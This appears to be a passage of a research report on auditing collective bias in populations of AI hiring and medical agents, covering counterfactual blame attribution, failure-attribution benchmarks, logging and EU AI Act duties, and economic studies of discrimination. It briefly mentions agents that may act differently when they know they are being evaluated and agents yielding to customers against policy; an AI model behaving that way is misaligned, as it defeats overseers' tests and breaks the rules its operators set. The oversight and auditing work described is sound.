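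## Can one harmful decision be traced back through the agents?

An auditor can sometimes trace one harmful decision back through the agents, but the result is usually a probability and may not identify any single agent. Shapley values describe an agent's average effect over many runs, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know why the agents rejected her in her case.

### From a rate to a single case

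Suppose a population of hiring agents rejects 52% of applications under women's names and 40% of the same applications under men's names. Jane's application is one of those it rejected. Would it have approved the same application under the name John?

An auditor can use the rejection rates to prove that the population of agents discriminates, but not to determine whether it did so in Jane's case. Out of every 100 applications, the agents must reject at least 12 from women that they would approve from men. The number could be as high as 52 if the agents also reject some men whom they would approve as women. The chance that Jane's sex made the difference is therefore between 12/52, or 23%, and 100%.

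### Why there may be no culprit

Even if Jane's sex did make the difference, there may be no agent to blame. Imagine that the Llama 3.1 agents from the naming game were choosing a team leader, John or Jane, instead of M or Q. By the time the population settles on John, nearly every agent is repeating a choice that worked last time. If any one of them had picked Jane, the others would still have agreed on John. The early choices mattered more, but each one shifted the odds only slightly, and the agents that made them followed the same policy as the rest.

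An agent's vote can also explain a rejection without explaining the bias. In the earlier example of two screeners who must both say yes, an applicant from group B may pass the first and fail the second. The second screener's vote caused the rejection, but that screener passes half of each group, so it shows no bias on its own.

### Asking what would have happened

A structural causal model has an equation for each event or choice, which calculates the outcome from the earlier events that influence it and a random term, often called noise. To work out what would have happened in a particular case if one action had been different, the auditor finds the random terms that fit the actual events, changes that action, and recalculates everything after it with the same random terms.

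Suppose the hiring population draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and approves a woman if the number is below 0.48 and a man if it is below 0.60. Jane was rejected, so her number was at least 0.48. She would have been approved as John if her number was also below 0.60. Given her rejection, the probability of that is 0.12/0.52, or 23%.

If the population instead approves men when the number is above 0.40, their approval rate is still 60%. But it would have approved John on every number for which it rejected Jane, so the probability is 100%. An auditor can't distinguish these two models from approval rates alone, however much data they collect.

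In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) exclude models like the second one by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that a higher random number always pushes a choice in the same direction. This assumption matters because, in a simulation where they knew the true model, putting the possible choices in the wrong order sometimes caused large errors.

### Effects that travel through other agents

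Changing one agent's action also changes what other agents do later. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect on the outcome that comes from changes in particular agents' later choices.

Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments and a clinician, also simulated, can override them. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended E. Perhaps E is the better treatment. Or perhaps E would have prompted the clinician to step in and choose something else. To separate these explanations, they compare three versions of events:

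1. The AI recommends E, and both agents respond as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI acts exactly as in the second version, but the clinician makes the choices from the first.

The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in the third version minus the chance in the second. The AI's recommendations are the same in both, so any improvement comes from the clinician's choices.

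The experiment covered 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have given a failed treatment at least an 80% chance of success. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the benefit of a better recommendation can therefore depend on how the clinician would have reacted to it. When the clinician never overrode the AI, the effect was zero, as expected.

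### Dividing the effect in one medical case

A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides an action's total effect among the paths it travels through. In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually failed. Using drugs that raise blood pressure instead would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success.

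They first calculated the chance of success if both agents had later acted as they would have after the drugs, but the patient had still received ventilation at step 10. It was 37.4%, so this much of the effect travels through the agents. The other 44.6 percentage points come from what the drugs would have done to the patient. They then used the Shapley value to divide the agents' part:

| Route | Share of the total effect |
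|---|---|
| The patient's condition | 54.4% |
| The AI's later recommendations | 26.5% |
| The clinician's own later choices | 19.1% |

One possible use is assigning blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment will affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the change. Leaving out the AI's share would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10.

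The researchers also tested the method on 8,728 alternative actions. The sum of the effect through the AI and the effect through the clinician differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it.

The method can understate the influence of agents that mostly send messages. In another experiment, a language model told two actors which objects to fetch and where to take them. When the researchers forced one actor to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because it could affect the world only through the actors. By the same logic, if only the last agent in a hiring team can approve or reject, the method would assign that agent all of the effect that passes through agents, however much the others persuaded it. An auditor would learn more by overriding the other agents' messages.

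### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test is a simpler way to look for a cause. Under this test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Like leave-one-out, the test fails when agents can stand in for one another. If five agents vote unanimously to reject Jane, no single vote counts as a cause, because the other four would still reject her.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility:

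1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before this agent's action would decide the outcome. For five agents voting by majority, that gives:

| Votes to reject and approve | Other votes that must change | Responsibility of each agent that voted to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 and 0 | 2 | 1/3 |

These degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. The more completely a population agrees on a harmful choice, the lower each member's degree is. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501. This is awkward for collective bias, which often ends in unanimity.

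Agents with more power can have a higher degree of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. The first voter has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the second has 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because none of them knows who has the live bullets. Neither measure includes intentions, so they can't be used to determine who acted wrongly.

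### When agents react to one another

Standard definitions of a cause can give strange answers when one agent's choice depends on another's. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies.

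In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin, who always poisons the other drink, poisons the wine. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's influential definition of causation allows an auditor to change the bodyguard's choice while holding the assassin's fixed. The victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Something similar could happen in hiring if a screener can highlight either Jane's experience or her qualifications, and a biased reviewer always finds fault with whichever one the screener didn't highlight.

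The corrected definition starts with the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the outcome. Within such a set, an action counts as a cause only if its agent would have had the same information when choosing. In the poisoning, changing the assassin's action alone would have prevented the outcome, so the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

The researchers tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games that a team of two programmed agents failed to win. Correcting the older definitions changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the degrees were calculated. The total can exceed 100% because it adds the changes for both agents.

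Even under the corrected definition, an outcome often has many causes. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, the agents could have won in 19 different minimal ways.

### Reading a transcript for the agent at fault

Other methods search a trace, the record of what each agent did, for the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, built from 184 failed tasks. Three experts labelled the "decisive error" in each task, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best methods tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

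In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures with known causes. It named the right agent in 64% to 70% of Who&When cases and the right step in 21% to 43%, depending on the type of system and whether the model saw the correct answer to the task. Newer scores for two other methods, ECHO and SDBL, are similar, at 63% to 69% for agents and 27% to 40% for steps, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (May 2026) still put accuracy at naming the agent below 55%, a figure that was already out of date.

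FAMAS, from 2025, gives agents suspicion scores using spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique that identifies parts of a program that are more active in failed runs than in successful ones. When identical agents all take part in every run, their activity may differ little between failed and successful runs.

The larger problem is that these methods assume an agent made a mistake. An agent that says M after two failed matches has made no mistake, and neither has a fair screener whose decisions combine badly with another screener's. There may also be no known correct decision about Jane. If an auditor asks a language model which agent was at fault, the model will probably name one anyway.

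Better benchmarks don't remove this assumption. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the newer Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, which its creators made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the outcome changed. Its labels are more reliable because each failure contains a deliberately inserted error, but this also makes it a poor test for biases that arise without a faulty step. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of its cases still have several acceptable answers.

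### Testing a suspected cause

An auditor can test a guess about the cause by running the agents again. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a replay like the one Chen and colleagues used, editing a message or plan at the suspected step. In the paper's main tests, these edits turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the guesses.

They also reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and found 14 uncertain. In seven of those cases, they saw no clear error at the labelled step, and in five, poor coordination made it unclear which agent was responsible. Sometimes any one of several edits could repair the same failure, so they think looking for a single culprit is often a mistake.

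Rerunning the agents from a saved state may also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a transcript can't show which events caused a failure and which merely happened alongside it. They call for reruns from a saved state, with evidence that the restored system behaves like the original. In their test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model, they restored 24 saved states of a task in which tools failed at random. The continuation differed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

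The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. The restored copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the omission. Once the researchers restored the position too, all 24 continuations matched the original.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. The auditor can instead rerun Jane's case many times from the suspected message, with and without an edit to it. Suppose the agents reject her in 80 of 100 reruns with the original message and in 50 of 100 with a fairer one. The original message then raises her chance of rejection by 30 percentage points. By the same reasoning as before, the probability that the fairer message would have prevented her actual rejection is between 30/80 and 50/80, or about 38% to 63%, before allowing for sampling error. Editing a different agent's message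 could give a similar range, and both messages could have been necessary for the rejection.

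## What has to be logged?

To audit a population of agents, someone has to record whom each decision affected, what every agent saw before it acted, and how the operator set up the population. These records take little space; a full log of a naming game with 24 agents is about two megabytes. The log is harder to obtain when the agents belong to several companies, and privacy law limits what it can contain about the people affected. From December 2027 the EU will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but its rules don't mention exchanges between systems.

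### From the methods to the record

Even in tests of single agents, final outcomes can hide faulty tasks and differences in behaviour. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined logs of 13 models on a benchmark where an agent handles an airline's customer service. Half of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty, for example because the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Without them, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Models with similar scores could also behave differently. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade.

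Kirgis and colleagues want logs to cover an agent's inputs, its steps and its outputs, including how the grader judged the result. They write about benchmarks. In a population, the auditor also needs to know how the agents were connected, and each method of auditing depends on different fields:

| Field | Purpose | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of each decision | Calculating the gap between groups | There is no bias measure |
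| Group of each person affected | Calculating the gap between groups | The auditor knows how many people the agents rejected, but not whether they were mostly women |
| Start and end of each run, including memory resets | Treating the run as the unit of evidence | Chance swings within one run look like strong evidence |
| Model version and sampling settings | Rerunning the group without an agent, or with another in its place | A change of model can look like the effect of the removal |
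| Prompts, tools and the rule for combining decisions | Rerunning the same system | The reruns test a different system |
| Pairing rule or network | Letting the remaining agents meet as before | The bias may even change direction |
| Memory snapshots | Starting reruns from a known state | The auditor can't separate old habits from new ones |
| Sender, receiver and order of each message | Tracing one decision back | Nobody can tell which agent influenced which |
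| Exact text each agent saw | Replacing one message and keeping the rest | The auditor has to guess what the agent responded to |
| Random seeds and tool results | Staying close to the original run | Reruns drift apart for unrelated reasons |

The exact text each agent saw is the easiest of these to lose. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent's instructions can come from the task, the surrounding software and the model's provider, so even its operator may struggle to reconstruct what it saw. In a population, each agent also reads other agents' messages, which the software may have shortened. Small details such as the order of a list can matter too. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, most of the populations that agreed at once did so by choosing the first name on the list, which a log of answers alone would not reveal.

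*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) adds the context of the exercise to what has to be logged. In its worked example, the agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but nobody had explicitly told them that this was an evaluation. An auditor who suspects that agents behave differently in tests needs this information.

Recording memory states can also save the auditor a round of testing. Forty logged runs of the game in which Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M contain 24 × 40 = 960 third choices. If the eight likely memories were equally common, each would precede 120 of those choices. After two failed matches, agents that had started with M would go back to it about 102 times out of 120, while those that had started with Q would go back to Q about 54 times out of 120. The difference is about seven times its standard error, so the auditor could find the source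 of the bias from the log alone. Without the memory states, the auditor would see only 960 choices with somewhat more Ms than Qs.

### How large is the log?

A small naming game of 15 rounds, with 24 pairings in each, has 360 interactions and takes 720 model calls, an average of 30 per agent. We assume the full prompt, answer and settings take up 3 kilobytes per call, about 500 words of text.

| What the auditor logs | Model calls | Storage |
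|---|---|---|
| One run with 24 agents | 720 | 2.2 megabytes |
| 40 such runs | 28,800 | 86 megabytes |
| One run with a million agents, 30 calls each | 30 million | 90 gigabytes |

Even the log for a million agents would fit on a laptop. The rules of the game are the same in every prompt, so a program could store them once. If the rest took 200 bytes per call, and each agent made 30 calls, the log would take up only 6 gigabytes. The agents might need more calls than that to agree, however, and the log would grow in proportion.

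Agents that read long documents produce larger logs. At 100 kilobytes per call and 30 calls a day, a million agents would produce 3 terabytes a day, or roughly 550 terabytes in six months. Much of that would be repeated text. If 24 agents read the same application, the log can hold one copy and 24 references to it.

Reading the log may cost more than storing it. Kirgis and colleagues used language models to search transcripts for particular behaviour, and they recommend checking the results against human judgements. They accept that this is expensive for very long transcripts, but argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than doing additional runs. That may be true when the aim is to find out what went wrong in a task, but a collective bias is a pattern across runs, so an auditor can't as easily do fewer runs in order to read more closely. A simple program can calculate the gap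 in every run, though, so the language model needs to read only a sample.

### Why a log can't replay a run exactly

Even with a complete log, an auditor usually can't reproduce the events it records. Models draw their answers at random, and *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify agents, warns that the same prompt may lead to materially different actions. Recording the seed, the number that starts a program's random sequence, helps if the auditor controls the computer that runs the model. Companies that host models often don't let users set a seed, or don't promise that the same seed will give the same answer. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences between computers can occasionally change a word.

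Such differences add up. If each of the 720 calls had a 99.9% chance of matching the original, all of them would match only about 49% of the time. With a 99% chance per call, they would all match less than once in a thousand attempts. One different answer also changes what other agents read next.

The model may also no longer be available. Anyone with the hardware can run the three Llama models from the original naming experiment, because Meta published their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Other people can run Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if Anthropic makes it available. A company can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so a log that records only the name may not identify which version ran.

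The auditor can instead use statistical replay, rerunning the population many times from a recorded state and looking at the spread of outcomes. Suppose a hiring population ended up favouring men. It does so again in 21 of 40 reruns from empty memories, and in 38 of 40 from a snapshot of the agents' memories after the first week. The setup alone doesn't clearly favour men or women, so something in the first week probably settled the outcome. More snapshots would narrow down when that happened. The auditor learns how often each outcome follows from a recorded state, but still can't say what would have happened in the original run if one message had been different.

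Statistical replay works only if the model still behaves as it did, which the auditor can check by rerunning, say, 1,000 prompts from the log. Suppose the model originally chose John 560 times and now chooses him 610 times. The difference of 5 percentage points is more than twice its standard error of 2.2 points, so the model or its settings have probably changed. The reruns would then be evidence about today's population, which may be a poor guide to the one that rejected people last year.

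If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor has only the recorded answers to work with. For a task as small as the naming game, these may be enough to estimate the agent's policy in the memory states it visited often and simulate populations from that estimate, as Flint and colleagues did with fresh measurements. For agents that write free text, few situations recur often enough to estimate a policy this way.

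### When the agents have different owners

A company can see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern they are part of. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. Many companies can't even see everything their own agents do. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

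To join several companies' logs, an auditor has to know which agent is which. The same agent may appear as "screener 2" in one log and "external client" in another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that existing login tokens don't help much because each works with a single service, so it can't link an agent's dealings with several services or link an agent to the helpers it creates. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of a system its own identifier, which could also list the copies that created it and those it created. An identifier for the model alone would be useless in a naming game, where all 24 agents would share it. Even with an identifier for each copy, hundreds of agents could run under one stolen or shared identifier, and they would appear in the log as a single agent.

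Mismatched clocks also cause errors. Suppose company B's clock is two seconds behind company A's. A's agent sends a note at 10:00:05, and B's agent replies half a second later, which B logs as 10:00:03.5. In the combined log the reply comes before the note, and an auditor might conclude that B's agent influenced A's. It is safer to number every message and record which messages an agent had read before it wrote the next one. The auditor can then work out the order from these records instead of the clocks. If sender and receiver both log each message, the auditor can also spot one that is missing from either side. But according to *AI Identity*, no standard ensures that different organisations' logs agree, refer to the same events or even use compatible formats.

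Owners may also regard their prompts as trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues describe levels of access to activity logs. An auditor could receive summary statistics, records without identities, or full records. The owner could open all the records, only those that match approved searches, or only specific ones for which the auditor gives a compelling reason.

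Each restriction rules out some methods. Statistics for every run are enough to detect a bias, but an auditor can't rerun a population of agents if the owner has blacked out their prompts. The owner would have to run the auditor's tests itself, or all the owners could enter their agents in a shared test environment, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If one owner refuses, the others can substitute a plausible agent of their own, but the result then depends on how closely the substitute matches the missing agent.

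A log's owner could edit it, but a hash chain makes edits detectable. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks every later link. If the owner sends the newest fingerprint to an outsider every day, it can't change earlier entries unnoticed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records at every stage of an agent's work. A chain can't prove that the owner logged everything, which is another reason for both sides to record each message.

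### Recording sex and ethnicity

An auditor can't measure a gap between groups without knowing which group each person belongs to, and privacy law gives some of that information its strictest protection. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, which organisations may use only under narrow exceptions. Sex is personal data but not in a special category.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened one of the exceptions in July 2026. The AI Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them, to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use such systems, and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary. It gives particular weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which fairly describes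 agents that remember earlier decisions. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

A company may use this data only if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. Such data is enough for the tests with invented applications from Jane and John, because the auditor chooses the labels. The auditor needs real labels to find out how the population of agents treats its actual applicants. The company must then replace identities with codes, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends. An outside auditor presumably counts as another party, and may have to send the calculation to the company and receive only the result.

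The company can keep the labels for each applicant's sex and ethnicity apart from the log. The log identifies applicants by case number, and a second file, under someone else's control, matches case numbers to labels. For each run, the person who controls the second file releases only totals. Suppose the agents approved 104 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women. Those four numbers are enough to calculate the gap in approval rates, and the company can keep them after deleting the labels. But nobody can use them later to check a different measure, such as the gap among people who would have repaid a loan. Totals can also reveal an individual's result if a run includes only one applicant from an ethnic minority.

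Even after the labels are separated, the messages still contain "Jane" and "she". Deleting those words would destroy the evidence of what the agents saw. Reid and colleagues describe a technique for data that passes between organisations, in which agents handle placeholders and separate software holds the real values. A company could apply this technique to the stored log and put the names back for a rerun. The company should not give the agents placeholders during an audit, because they would then have no name to respond to.

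*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests a trusted intermediary that holds identities and reveals them only when necessary. In the EU, the ban on other parties accessing ethnicity data may rule this out, unless the intermediary is a separate department of the same company.

### What rules and standards require

None of the current EU rules explicitly requires a record of interactions between AI systems. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and doesn't specify which fields hiring and lending systems must log.

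Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. All three articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

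Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common requirements and an information model for logging events. The European draft EN 18229-1 covers logging under the Act, and BSI opened it for comment in Britain in May (*BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that neither standard was final.

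| Rule or proposal | What it asks for | Status | Interactions between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of relevant events | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No mention |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keeping logs for at least six months | Same dates | No mention |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Common requirements for logging events | Final draft in June 2026 | No mention in its statement of scope |
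| EN 18229-1 | Logging that supports compliance with the Act | Draft in June 2026 | No mention in a summary by the German engineering association VDE |
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | Activity logs held by deployers and tool providers | Research proposal | Includes dealings with other agents |

A scope statement is too short to settle what the detailed requirements contain. The summary of EN 18229-1 mentions changes in a system's environment, and that environment might include another company's agent.

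The Act may also cover some interactions indirectly. If one company sells a team of hiring agents as a single system, messages between those agents could count as events relevant to risk. But on a marketplace where agents with different owners interact, each company has to keep only the logs it controls. The amended Article 25 requires a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on information and technical access, but an unrelated company whose agent is on the other side of a deal isn't a supplier. Bodies that enforce equality law can request records kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority, but this doesn't help if nobody logged the interactions.

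A six-month retention period is short for a bias that forms slowly. If a population of agents develops a bias in January and an auditor arrives in September, the company may already have deleted the logs that would explain it. *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that some logs should outlast the agents themselves, because harm can appear later or a new agent can take over an old one's memory. Model providers may not have copies, since some promise business customers that they will keep no logs.

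Many populations of agents may never come under these duties. The European Parliament and Council decided that a high-risk system already in use before the start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company's hiring agents could start work in 2026 and learn from one another's decisions to favour men, arguably without any change in their design.

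## How do economists find discrimination that no market participant practises?

Economists find this kind of discrimination by following people through a chain of decisions instead of testing one decision alone. In their clearest case, fewer women than men saw a job advertisement, apparently because shops were willing to pay more for women's attention. Newer methods can separate bias in a decision from bias already present in an applicant's file. Economists can't, however, rerun a market to see whether it would turn out the same way.

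### A job advertisement that fewer women saw

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). The website ran one simple advertisement on Facebook in 191 countries, aimed at all men and women over 18. It set the same maximum bid for both sexes.

Facebook fills each advertising space through an automatic auction that weighs each advertiser's bid and a prediction of how likely the user is to click. The website that placed the ad offered up to $0.20 a click, and raised this to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where too few people were seeing the ad.

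Facebook showed the ad 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a difference of 28%. The gap was widest in middle age:

| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Men's excess | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
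| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The program can't have learned that women ignore such ads, because women of every age clicked on them more often than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether it had picked up local prejudice about women's work. They compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality, and none of these predicted the size of the gap. The comparison on legal equality is fairly weak, though, because that index covered only 42 countries.

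The ad may have reached fewer women partly because few women use Facebook in some of the countries where it ran. Lambrecht and Tucker reject the explanation that there were fewer women to reach, because women made up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide. But women held only 44% of profiles, the same as their share of the ad's impressions. Small countries also counted for nearly as much as large ones, because the website paused each campaign after about 5,000 viewers. Differences between countries can't explain the whole gap if the result holds in the United States, where most Facebook users were women, and three smaller American tests suggest that it does. Men received 59% of the impressions on Google's advertising network (leaving out users of unknown sex), 56% on Twitter and 86% on Instagram. Instagram was the only platform where men also clicked more.

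The remaining explanation is price. Facebook recommends a bid for each group of users, and Lambrecht and Tucker collected these recommendations for every country. The average was $0.45, and it was about $0.05 higher for women. The difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44, roughly where the gap in impressions was widest. This may be because women are more likely to buy something after clicking on an ad, as they were in data from a separate online retailer. If shops outbid the careers website for women more often than for men, the website reaches fewer women even though nobody decided that women shouldn't see job ads.

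The website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, about $0.12. This is consistent with the explanation, because the website paid only when it won an auction and would have lost the expensive ones.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on bids suggestive rather than conclusive, since they couldn't see the other advertisers' bids or the program itself. They also dismissed the idea that Facebook might be trying to collect equal numbers of clicks from each group, because clicks varied widely between age groups. But men and women produced nearly the same number of clicks overall, 3,570 and 3,507. The comparison of age groups can't rule out that Facebook balances clicks by sex, though nothing shows that it does.

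Reading the program's code wouldn't have helped a regulator much. The regulator would probably have found that it was designed to keep advertisers' costs down, which looks harmless until one knows what other advertisers are bidding. An auditor who reads the prompt of every agent in a population has the same problem.

### Fair bidders in an unfair auction

Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen even when every advertiser meets a strict standard of fairness, which requires that people who are alike for a given purpose have similar chances. People are alike for a job ad if they have similar qualifications, and for a grocery ad if they are similarly likely to buy groceries.

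Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified, and a careers website bids for each of them 80% of the time. A grocery shop bids for the woman 50% of the time and for the man 25% of the time, because she is likelier to buy. The shop always wins when both bid. If p is the shop's chance of bidding and q is the website's, the chance of seeing the job ad is:

(1 − p) × q

That comes to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for the woman and 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% for the man. The website treated them identically, and the shop's reason for distinguishing them had nothing to do with jobs.

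Changing the rule that picks the winning advertiser doesn't solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that, except in trivial cases, for any two purposes and any such rule, advertisers that are each fair alone can produce unfair outcomes when they compete.

As a remedy, they propose choosing the advertiser at random before either one looks at the user. If a coin toss gives each space to the shop or the website, the job ad reaches 40% of men and 40% of women. However, more spaces stay empty. In the example, the woman's chance of seeing any ad falls from 90% to 65%.

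Having the website bid more for women until the totals match can hide the problem instead of solving it. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified women are new mothers, and the shop always outbids the website for them. By bidding more, the website could reach all 60 of the other women and match a rate of 60% among men, while no new mother sees the ad. An audit by sex alone would miss this. In any case, when Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run a separate campaign for women, Facebook refused it as a breach of employment law.

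### What a correspondence audit can find

The standard test for discrimination in hiring is the correspondence audit. Researchers invent applicants, randomly assign them names that signal a sex or ethnicity, send their applications to real employers and count the replies. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference in replies must come from the name.

For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new graduates across the United States. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men got 18% to 28% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical white men. Morla and colleagues use the same design to test single AI agents.

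A correspondence audit measures only the decision it tests. An audit of employers who recruit through a careers website could find perfect equality even if few women see the ad, because the invented women apply regardless. The audit also keeps the rest of the application the same for men and women, so it can't detect the disadvantage real women face if they have less experience to list because someone turned them away earlier.

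### Judging an employer on four replies

Correspondence audits usually send each employer only a few applications, so they are better at detecting discrimination in a market than at identifying which employers discriminate. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) work out how much these audits can reveal about a single employer.

Suppose an employer receives two applications under white names and two under Black names, and calls back only the two with white names. An employer that ignores race and calls back two of the four will pick that pair one time in six. The result looks like weak evidence of discrimination on its own, but the other employers in the experiment provide more evidence.

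In one well-known American experiment, Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the employers that called back two applicants ignored race. Of all the employers that called back two, 34% chose only the white pair. The probability that an employer who did so ignores race is therefore at most:

(1/6) × 0.56 / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

So at least 73% of these employers discriminate. In a more recent experiment, the same method gives at least 85%, but a statistical model fitted to the same data gives only 62%, so the answer depends a good deal on the assumptions.

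Sending more applications to each employer makes discrimination easier to detect. In the model that Kline and Walters prefer, 17% of employers discriminate by race. With ten applications to each employer, they could identify 7% to 10% of these while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 employers, that means 12 to 17 correct accusations and at most one or two false ones, so most accusations would be right, although most employers that discriminate would be missed. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, applied similar methods to large companies and identified 23 as discriminating against Black applicants, with the expected share of false findings held to 5%.

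An auditor could use this approach on a marketplace where many companies run their own hiring agents, but the calculation assumes that an employer judges each application separately. Kline and Walters tested this assumption on their data and found it reasonable. Agents that remember past applicants or read one another's decisions could easily violate it.

### Splitting a gap into direct and systemic parts

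*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) extends the audit to earlier decisions. Direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats two people whose files are otherwise identical. Systemic discrimination is a difference in treatment that arises because discrimination earlier or elsewhere made the files themselves differ. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

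To write this as a formula, let R(name, file) be the hiring rate for a given name on a given kind of file. R(woman, man's file), for example, is the rate for files that men really have, after the researcher has put women's names on them. Then:

total = R(man, man's file) − R(woman, woman's file)

direct = R(man, man's file) − R(woman, man's file)

systemic = R(woman, man's file) − R(woman, woman's file)

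The last two lines always sum to the total because the middle quantity cancels. All three compare men and women who started out equally qualified.

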